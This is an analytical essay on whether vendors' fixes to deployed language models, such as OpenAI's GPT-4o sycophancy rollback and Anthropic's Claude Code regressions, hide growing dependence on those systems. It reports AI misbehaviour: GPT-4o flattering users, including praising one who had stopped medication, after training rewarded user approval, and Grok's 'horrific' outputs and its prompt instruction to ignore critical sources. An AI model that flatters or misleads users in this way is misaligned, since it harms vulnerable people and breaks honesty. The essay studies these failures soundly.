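# Whether fixing incidents in deployed AI systems hides growing dependence on them

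## What counts as a patch, and how could patches hide dependence?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Most people use these models through a chat page, an app or another firm's product, while a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI runs the model. Because the vendor runs the model, it can keep changing the system after release, and it commonly does so when something has gone wrong.

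An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or noticeably failed its users. Official definitions are often narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has happened. The public AI Incident Database also includes near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The broad definition used here fits what vendors do, since they fix many things that have annoyed people without injuring anyone.

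A patch is any change that a vendor makes to a deployed system in response to an incident or complaint. A hotfix is a patch that ships quickly, with less testing than an ordinary release, and a rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem (a published account of what failed, why, and what will change), describes two patches and one change that was not a patch. In March 2026, Anthropic patched Claude Code, its programming assistant, by lowering the default amount of reasoning after users complained that long reasoning made the program seem frozen. Later that month, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, to make them cheaper and quicker to resume. This was an ordinary optimisation because it was not a response to an incident or complaint, but it had a bug that kept deleting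 the model's record of its own reasoning at every later turn. Anthropic patched the bug on 10 April.

### The layers of a deployed model

A vendor can change a deployed model at five layers, more or less separately.

| Layer | What it is | What a change can alter | How the vendor undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | Any behaviour, in every product built on the model | Restores earlier weights, and loses the newer version's improvements |
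| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before the user's text | Tone, habits and scope in one product | Deletes or restores lines of text |
| Guardrail | A filter, classifier or rule that blocks or changes inputs, outputs or actions | What gets through, whatever the model tends to write | Sends traffic back to the earlier filter |
| Harness | The software that manages the model's prompts, memory, tools and settings | What the model sees and how long it works | Resets a default or ships another software version |
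| Serving infrastructure | Servers, networks and their configuration | Speed and availability, often for several products at once | Restores an earlier configuration, or rebuilds machines |

Changes to the weights take longest, because the vendor must train the model further and then check everything else it does. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on good answers. The model then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI then runs the model on test sets, has in-house experts try it, checks its safety, and tries it on a small group of users. It shipped five major updates of this kind in about a year.

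Even a small change can require strict checks. *LLM Post-Training as Brownfield Maintenance* (2026) describes a team that wanted to improve a deployed model's competitive programming. The team swapped in 9,697 new training examples, about 1.5% of its roughly 650,000 code examples. It would ship the result only if programming scores rose and scores on two mathematics benchmarks fell by no more than one point. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put major releases at one or two a year and proposed a stopgap, a learned prefix of 50 "virtual tokens" placed before the user's text, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prefix adds 0.003% to the parameter count of one Llama 2 model.

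A system prompt is text, so a vendor can edit it in an evening. When the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday. It began rolling back the model itself on Monday, which took around 24 hours. Such quick edits can also introduce mistakes. In February 2025 an xAI employee added a line to the prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot, telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted the line in the public prompt, and xAI's chief engineer told them the company had removed it at once (Fortune, 2025).

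An instruction in a prompt can change how a model behaves without changing what it learned in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. While training a "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the beginning of that instruction as "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction. Separately, it addressed the cause by dropping the reward signal and filtering the creature words out of its training data.

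How fast a guardrail can change depends on how it works. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) distinguishes signatures, which can ship rapidly, from trained detection models, which need more validation because a new version may flag different things and block a customer's legitimate traffic. Developers run the old and new versions side by side so they can switch back instantly. In another design, a model reads a written policy each time it judges a message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that the company can revise such a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, this design uses more computing time, up to 16% of the total in some launches, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

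Harness changes ship like other software and may reach only some users. The Claude Code bug passed code reviews and several kinds of test and lasted from 26 March to 10 April, but Anthropic found no effect on customers who called the model directly through its API. A code change can also alter a model's instructions. In July 2025, a code update at xAI brought obsolete instructions back into Grok, with results the company called "horrific". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code and published a new system prompt.

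Faults in the serving infrastructure can have the widest effects. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update at OpenAI conflicted with an internal login service, and errors rose in ChatGPT, Codex and the API at the same time. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables or corrupts several apparently separate systems at once. Engineers rolled back the configuration within about 50 minutes, according to OpenAI's status page (OpenAI, 2026). But the deployment system also had a latent fault, one that had not yet caused a visible failure. An automated process reapplied the bad configuration, and a second disruption of about half an hour followed.

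Undoing an infrastructure change can also be slow. In June 2025 a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off the network. Error rates in ChatGPT peaked at about 35%, and full recovery took about 15 hours. OpenAI acknowledged that the recovery was slow partly because engineers lacked an emergency tool for reconnecting the machines. Some faults are outside the vendor's control. According to OpenAI, a maintenance error at one of its infrastructure suppliers disrupted the same products in July 2026, and the supplier's automatic defences against attack traffic disrupted them again after the first recovery.

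### Heavy use and systemic dependence

Usage figures are a poor measure of dependence. The classic reason comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which defines one party's dependence on another as rising with its investment in goals the other controls and falling with the availability of those goals elsewhere. Emerson added that any assessment of dependence must include what the alternatives would require. For example, a substitute that takes a month to set up is of little use on the day of an outage.

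Suppose a translator uses a chatbot every day but works without it one day a month to check that they still can. In an outage, the translator would lose some time. An accountant uses the same chatbot only once a year, on the night a filing is due, but has no other way to finish the filing. The accountant uses the chatbot far less than the translator but depends on it more. The translator has a tested fallback, which is another way to do the work when the AI system fails.

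Dependence becomes systemic when a system's failure would harm many people or organisations at once because they lack working fallbacks. Firms can create this dependence through individually sensible choices. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a study of British financial regulation, points out that when a sector builds on the same few models, it acquires a shared dependency that no firm can see or remove on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application that uses it, and that separately developed models may still share weaknesses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats the failure of one widely used model and the joint failure of several as separate levels of risk. A second vendor is good protection if one model fails, but may not help if several fail together.

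Market concentration is therefore a less reliable measure of dependence than it seems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, reports that three model providers hold 80% of the market, but that most application developers keep "hot backups", connections to another provider that are ready to take over. The market share overstates dependence if those backups work, but it may not if they run through the same cloud supplier or have never carried a full load. Backups also don't help an employee who can no longer do the task without a model.

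### Three claims and their rival

The suspicion that patches hide dependence bundles together three claims:

- Dependence is growing: more people and organisations would be harmed together by a failure than before.
- Patches conceal it, by removing the failures that would have revealed it.
- Patches cause it, by raising trust, so that people hand over more work and let their fallbacks go.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, dependence might grow only because firms cut staff to save money, or patches might conceal a dependence that has not changed in years. The causal claim is the hardest to test because it requires estimating what users would have done had the faults remained. Experiments can test whether greater reliability makes people check less.

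Patches can hide dependence even when they work perfectly and nobody means to conceal anything. After a wrong answer, people know that they have to check, and after an hour's outage, they know whether they can work without the service. When patches make outages rare, people lose these chances to test their fallback, and it can decay without anyone noticing. For example, the employee who knew the manual method may leave, or the contract with the second supplier may lapse. The goblin instruction is a different kind of concealment, since it suppressed a symptom and left the fault in the weights. That can matter for safety, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone has a fallback.

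Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) raised an earlier, larger-scale version of this worry. It described two catastrophes, one slow and one ending in sudden breakdowns, and rejected the stereotype of a powerful AI system suddenly taking control. In arguments like this, people solve the small versions of a problem and so never get the medium-sized failure that would have warned them, while automation spreads until society could not recover from many systems failing together. The version about today's services requires only that users lose practice and alternatives, not that the models have aims of their own.

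The rival account is that patches remove real faults and that use grows because the systems are useful. Anthropic's April repair stopped the deletion of reasoning. After the July outage, OpenAI fixed the bug in its deployment system as well as the configuration, which should make another common-cause failure less likely. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in the spring of 2025, and patches aren't needed to explain why people want help with writing and code. It is reasonable to rely more on a tool that has become more reliable. Leaving faults in place to keep users alert would do certain harm for a speculative benefit. Wide use also helps to find faults. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

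Both accounts predict fewer visible failures and more use, so observing both trends doesn't show which is right. The accounts differ on whether working fallbacks are disappearing and whether they would have disappeared anyway.

### A simple accounting

A short formula puts the visible and the hidden harm on the same scale:

Expected harm = N·p·s + q·N·(1−f)·c

N is the number of tasks people give the system in a year, which measures exposure to failure. The failure rate per task is p, and s is the harm per failure, so the first term is the everyday harm that users see and complain about. In the second term, q is the yearly chance of a common-cause failure, f is the share of tasks with a fallback, and c is the harm per unprotected task in such a failure. Since c is averaged over the whole year's tasks, it can be small even when each interrupted task causes considerable harm.

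The figures below are invented. The unit of harm is one ordinary failure.

| | Before the patches | After the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year (N) | 1 million | 4 million |
| Failure rate per task (p) | 1% | 0.2% |
| Harm per failure (s) | 1 | 1 |
| Yearly chance of a common-cause failure (q) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of tasks with a fallback (f) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Harm per unprotected task (c) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
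| Everyday harm | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Expected harm from common-cause failure | 2,000 | 24,000 |
| Total expected harm | 12,000 | 32,000 |

The patches cut the failure rate by four fifths, so visible harm fell from 10,000 to 8,000 units even though use quadrupled. But total expected harm rose from 12,000 to 32,000 units, because there were four times as many tasks and the share with no fallback tripled. In nine years out of ten, the new service causes 8,000 units of harm, which looks like progress. In the tenth, it causes 248,000, compared with the 30,000 the old service would have caused. Someone who watched the new service for five years would have a 59% chance of never seeing a bad year.

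The example leaves out the benefit of the extra tasks. Harm per task fell from 0.012 to 0.008. The three million additional tasks added 20,000 units of expected harm, so they were worth having if each did, on average, more than about 0.007 units of good, which is less than a hundredth of the harm of one ordinary failure. A useful service could easily do that much good. But an average also hides the fact that the people who gain from the extra tasks may not be the ones who suffer in the bad year.

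The table also doesn't show how much of the growth in use and loss of fallbacks the patches caused. If use would have quadrupled and fallbacks shrunk anyway, the patches halved expected harm, since an unpatched service at the new scale would have done 64,000 units. If the patches caused all of both changes, they added 20,000 units. Under the simple assumption that they caused the same share of each change, the break-even share is about 56%, above which the patches raised expected harm.

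Other simplifications could make the later total too high or too low. Better safeguards in the serving layer would lower q, and halving it would bring the later total to 20,000. If fallbacks had instead stayed at 80% of tasks, the total would be 16,000. However, the formula assumes that a task with a fallback loses nothing in an outage. It also assumes that c stays the same as use grows, although a backup supplier may be overloaded when everyone turns to it at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the consequences of a failure depend on the functions affected, the duration and the alternatives. It also distinguishes a shared weakness that brings down several services from a failure in one service that spreads to the next, and the formula covers only the shared weakness.

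Some of these quantities are also easier to measure than others. A vendor can count tasks. It can also estimate the failure rate, though Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a fault that recurs across many users is one incident or many. The share of tasks with a working fallback is much harder to measure because the evidence is scattered among customers. No single firm can fully observe how far its own substitutes would fail along with everyone else's, a point *The AI Resilience Gap* makes about the financial sector.

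## What did OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o fix?

The rollback of April 2025 removed a faulty update within days, but GPT-4o remained sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter users and agree with them. It stayed ChatGPT's default model for another 100 days, and OpenAI's own tests later found it much more sycophantic than its successor. When OpenAI then withdrew GPT-4o altogether, users protested, and the company restored it within a week.

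### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The *ChatGPT release notes* for that Friday mentioned better use of memory, stronger problem-solving and "subtle changes" in how the model responded. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the updated ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick". It also said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

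The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the weights are equal and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely.

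OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but others were more concerned about its tone and style. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but had not yet built that research into its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm done by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them.

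OpenAI released the update despite testers' unease because the user data were positive, and a week later it said this was "the wrong call". Overruling testers can be a sign of slipping standards, but the evidence was also flawed. Users' approval had helped to train the model and then to decide whether it was ready, so a model that had learned to win approval too well would look good on that test.

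### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend and began a rollback on Monday 28 April, which replaced the faulty weights with older ones. But restoring old weights does not change how a company trains new ones. OpenAI's two posts on the incident also don't include a sycophancy score for either version, so we can't tell how much the rollback reduced sycophancy.

OpenAI first published sycophancy scores with its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released at launch, describes a test built from conversations that resembled real use and could draw out a sycophantic reply. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the fast version of GPT-5 that replaced it scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI's release notes list no retraining of GPT-4o after April, so the 0.145 probably belongs to the version that the rollback restored.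 In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies from GPT-5 were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This addressed the training incentives directly, but a model trained on a score tends to do well on it, so an outside comparison is useful. Surge AI, a firm that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations about personal topics without knowing which model was which. The participants flagged sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's, a fall of about 78%, which is close to OpenAI's own estimate.

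The thumbs signal may not have been the root of the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study that measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, argues against blaming preference data. If that is right, giving less weight to users' ratings would not be enough. The users who tried the April update also liked it, which creates a commercial incentive that no rollback can remove.

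OpenAI's system card describes changing the system prompt as having a more limited effect than retraining, but *FIGS* (2026) found a large effect and a major drawback. It tested eight recent models with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to prioritise accuracy. The second prompt reduced sycophancy in every model but introduced a different fault by making them colder. For GPT-6 Astra, failures due to coldness rose from 0.9% to 15.5% of the test cases designed to catch them.

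### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI's first post promised changes to training, a choice of personalities and wider public input. Its second listed six changes to its process. Most of the evidence on what followed comes from OpenAI itself, in its release notes, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and later system cards such as the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

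| Promise | What followed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | OpenAI published scores for GPT-5 and repeated the tests when it changed the model's personality | Yes |
| Let behaviour problems block a launch | OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future releases | Unclear, since release notes list only what shipped |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for interested users | OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners | Partly |
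| Give hands-on testing more weight | OpenAI does not publish how it weighs testers' objections | Unclear |
| Announce even subtle changes, with known limitations | OpenAI listed limitations for voice and search updates in June 2025 | Unevenly |
| Offer several personalities | OpenAI launched four alongside GPT-5 | Yes |
| Seek wider public input | OpenAI used public comments in revising its rules for model behaviour in September 2025 | Yes |

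The sixth change in the second post, better testing of whether models follow OpenAI's written principles, overlaps with the first two rows. Adding a sycophancy test is the clearest success, because the lack of one was the most obvious gap in April.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain good and bad examples of how the company handled later problems. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. But on 10 January 2026, when it shortened the default reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, it accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too. It corrected the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February, and the notes describe the whole episode in an entry from that day.

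In July 2025 Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and arranged no independent verification. The GPT-5 scores appeared a week later, but they came from an internal test that outsiders could not repeat.

Independent measurements do not show that the industry has solved the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. All of them gave more reasons for the user's position than against it, and there was no significant trend since 2024. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, since a model can stop flattering users excessively and still give one-sided support. The tests also used APIs, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) warns that the same model can behave differently in its chat app.

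### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other models. It wanted one system to choose the right model for each question so that users would not have to. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that ordinary users got no notice period. Business and university customers kept the old models for 60 days, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API.

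Users protested immediately. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users had it back. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and reported no rise in sycophancy on its internal tests. In September it postponed the retirement of an old voice mode because some users found it special.

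GPT-4o's return was incomplete. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI began moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of which model the user had selected. People who valued GPT-4o as a confidant could therefore lose it in the conversations that mattered most to them.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o for the final time on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first removing it. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement on 29 January, so "plenty of notice" meant 15 days. In May 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. OpenAI explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work and preferred its warmth. It said newer models now offered better personalities and more control over tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

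Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so its share among people who could must have been higher than 0.1%. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Fewer people use it on any one day, but 0.1% of daily users could still have been a few hundred thousand people.

OpenAI at first left GPT-4o available through the API, but Wu reports that on 17 February it removed the version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed snapshot still on offer dated from November 2024, so even people with the technical skill to use the API had no exact substitute for the GPT-4o of 2025.

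### How many people rely on ChatGPT emotionally?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It has not published a separate figure for GPT-4o. 0.15% of 700 million weekly users would be about a million people. OpenAI is concerned about signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It cautions that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates may change considerably.

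According to the same announcement, 97% of the new GPT-5's answers counted as acceptable in an automated test using deliberately difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the August version. Clinicians also counted 42% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Their agreement on what a good answer was ranged from 71% to 77% across the sensitive topics they reviewed.

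These scores measure what the model writes, not how much users depend on it. Nearly every reply could encourage users to see their friends while just as many people continued to rely on the model. To find out whether reliance had fallen, OpenAI would have to follow users over time or see how they coped without the service. The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 came close to such a test, though nobody designed it as one.

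### Were users attached, or was GPT-5 worse?

Some of the evidence supports a simpler explanation of the protest, that GPT-5 was worse and customers complained. Willison (2025) quotes Altman admitting that the system for choosing between models had broken on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) thought people were upset because the new model was not noticeably better. thezvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* judges the fast version little better than GPT-4o apart from its personality and reduced sycophancy.

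Surge AI's experiment is the best available test because its evaluators did not know which model they were talking to, so they could not favor a familiar name. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied. That is a lead of only about 42 conversations in 850, though Surge AI calls it a clear preference. If the conversations were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The test also covered single topics such as venting and life advice, so it could not measure what a person values after a year of daily use.

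A slight difference in quality can't easily explain the grief many users expressed. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o campaign. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," a complaint that a better model could not have satisfied.

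The timing also suggests that a bad launch was not the whole explanation. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement, long after OpenAI had repaired the switching system and made its newer models warmer. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Many of these posts gave two reasons.

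Both studies overrepresent committed protesters. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, so the studies show why campaigners objected but offer little evidence of how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

Many people also objected to how OpenAI made the decision. In Lai's sample, 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also appealed to users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Expressions of grief were not similarly more common in the posts that mentioned a loss of choice. A notice period might have prevented some of the anger about rights without easing the loss for people who regarded GPT-4o as a friend.

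The "worse product" reading therefore explains part of the protest, but quality and attachment are hard to separate. The warmth that users missed was part of what made GPT-4o useful to them, and in excess, it was also the fault OpenAI was trying to remove. Flattery was probably not the main attraction, since Surge AI's evaluators noticed it in only 9% of answers. GPT-5 may not have been less empathetic, either. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, concludes that empathy did not account for the difference between them.

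These users did not see the other available chatbots as alternatives, so they were dependent in Emerson's sense. Their problem differs from that of the accountant with a filing due, and OpenAI's 0.1% figure suggests that by 2026 it affected few ChatGPT users. There is no evidence that the April rollback caused their attachment, which Altman said OpenAI had been tracking for about a year by August. But the rollback did little to reveal that attachment, because it removed a four-day-old update and returned people to the GPT-4o they knew.

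Users' attachment to GPT-4o limited what OpenAI could do next. OpenAI could undo the April update in about a day because hardly anyone had grown used to it. But after the August protest, it kept selling access to GPT-4o for six more months, even though it had measured the model as nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement.

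## How often do fixes create or conceal other faults?

On 23 April 2026, Anthropic explained why Claude Code had been disappointing users since March. Three changes, each addressing a real problem, had made the program worse. At least one was live on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April.

### Three changes to Claude Code

| What Anthropic did | Problem | Side effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
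| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Long pauses and heavy use of subscribers' allowances | Less capable answers | 4 March to 7 April |
| Cleared old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | The cost and delay of resuming them | The program went on deleting reasoning at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April |
| Added word limits to the system prompt | The wordiness of a new model, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation | 16 to 20 April |

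Only the effort change was a patch, but the other two still matter because patches pass through the same checks.

Anthropic chose to lower the default effort from high to medium after its tests showed that this made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added a startup notice and a selector to remind them, but most kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default and set an even higher one for Opus 4.7.

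The second change needs some background. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also store recently processed text, because reusing it takes less computing than processing it again. After an hour's break the stored text is gone, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. In a conversation of 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one message after a break could use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

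The bug left the model with only its latest block of reasoning, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also caused a mismatch between the conversation and the stored text, so the servers had to process more of it from scratch. This probably made the sessions more expensive, although the change that introduced the bug was meant to make them cheaper. Anthropic believes the extra processing is why some users ran through their allowances unusually fast.

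The word limits allowed the model at most 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or reads a file, and 100 words in final answers unless a task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed the 3% drop. The drop was small and lasted four days, so this change probably did the least harm. However, InfoQ reports that one user found brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic announced that it had removed the limits.

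### Why Anthropic's checks missed them

Some of Anthropic's staff were using test builds instead of the public version, so they did not see the faults that customers saw. The caching bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which ordinary tests seldom recreate. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning then suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, though customers in other sessions still encountered it. Engineers who tried the public version therefore often saw nothing wrong, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

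The three changes overlapped, which added to the confusion because users reported different symptoms depending on when and how they worked. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first attributed the complaints to changes Anthropic had made to reduce delays and token use. This was a fair account of the effort change, but it did not explain the forgetfulness. Having a plausible explanation may have delayed the search for other causes.

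How much worse the program became is uncertain. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files and found that Claude reasoned less and had shifted from researching first towards editing first. TrustedSec, a security company, measured a 47% drop in code quality. But Veracode, which tests code for security flaws, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These results are compatible if, as Anthropic concluded, the faults were in the software around the model.

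The episode also gives a little evidence about dependence. Nolan reports that several heavy users cancelled their subscriptions at a time when OpenAI's Codex was a popular alternative. People who can leave within weeks have some sort of fallback. Automated work is more worrying because people may not notice that it needs a fallback. A user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in a conversation but goes unnoticed in an automated pipeline until "3 tasks downstream".

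One of Anthropic's remedies increased its reliance on AI. Anthropic ran its AI code reviewer again on the changes that had introduced the caching bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now giving the reviewer more code as context and plans to release an improved version to customers.

This is a sensible repair, since people had already missed the bug. But catching one known bug does not show how many others the reviewer would miss, or how many false alarms it would raise. The repair also means Anthropic uses its models to check the software through which it sells them. If one faulty release weakened both the product and its reviewer, a common-cause failure, human reviewers would need enough practice to catch it. Anthropic's other remedies create less reliance on its models. It promised to have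 more staff use the public version, test every change to the system prompt more broadly, and release risky changes gradually after a waiting period.

### The hidden compiler fault of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem about three overlapping faults in Claude's serving infrastructure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes each of them.

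The largest known effect came from an error that sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the share over the whole period from 5 August to 4 September only as "a small percentage". The share of users affected at least once could be higher than the share of requests, because people send many requests.

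A second fault, a wrong setting on some servers, put odd characters or broken code into answers. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight days.

The third fault was in how the servers chose each next token. A language model scores every possible token. The server keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens, a step called "top-k", and draws one of them at random, favouring the likelier ones. Anthropic used an approximate method for this step because it is faster than finding the exact top tokens. On Google's TPU chips, the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the chip, translated the step wrongly. If the best token goes missing here, the server can only choose from the rest, so the text gets worse even though nothing crashes and the model's weights are intact. The fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

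InfoQ calls this a latent bug, and Anthropic's log refers readers to the postmortem for the technical details.

Changing a program to inspect a fault can hide the fault. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026), by Google's compiler team, describes a program that measured rounding error by rounding a number to a shorter form and subtracting the result from the original. For example, 0.1 becomes about 0.09998 in the shorter form, so the error should be about 0.00002. The compiler skipped the rounding and kept the number in its longer form, so the chip subtracted 0.1 from 0.1 and got zero. When engineers split the calculation in two to inspect the intermediate result, the chip had to write the number to memory in the shorter form. This rounded the number, and the fault disappeared.

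If an engineer had shipped that split as a workaround, users would have got correct answers while the fault stayed in the compiler. Months later, someone tidying the code might have removed the split because it seemed to serve no purpose, and the old fault would have looked new. Cano and colleagues avoided this by reading the numbers from the chip without splitting the calculation. They found the faulty step and forced the rounding there.

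More testing would help, but only up to a point. A programmer quoted by InfoQ criticised the apparent lack of unit tests in Anthropic's account. Unit tests check one small piece of code at a time. Google's compiler has nearly 200,000 test cases, but silent faults still get past them because programs can combine operations and settings in too many ways. Cano and colleagues therefore check for wrong results while another system searches for faster settings. In one case, this search flagged a fault a few days before it reached a customer, but the team did not fix it in time, and the customer's evaluation scores fell a hundredfold. In another, a customer was losing about 30% of its top search results, and the team could restore them at once because it was already working on a repair.

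That second case supports the rival view that patching simply makes the service safer. The team has fixed more than 142 compiler bugs, most of which would have silently corrupted results.

AI agents now find many of these bugs and draft the repairs. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), an expert developer of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, reviewed AI-written patches that had passed every test and found that some were still invalid. The agents generally produced fewer valid patches for silent errors than for crashes. At Google, a second group of agents reviews each draft, and a human maintainer must approve it. Cano and colleagues report that current models rarely make simple coding mistakes and fail mainly on assumptions that maintainers have never written down. The maintainer's check therefore depends on keeping maintainers who know those assumptions.

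Anthropic's users were again important in finding the faults of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks missed the problems at first and that numerous complaints led engineers to them. Complaints continued after Anthropic announced a repair. On 9 September Anthropic listed a bug affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as resolved, and on 12 September it added that the same bug had affected Opus 3.

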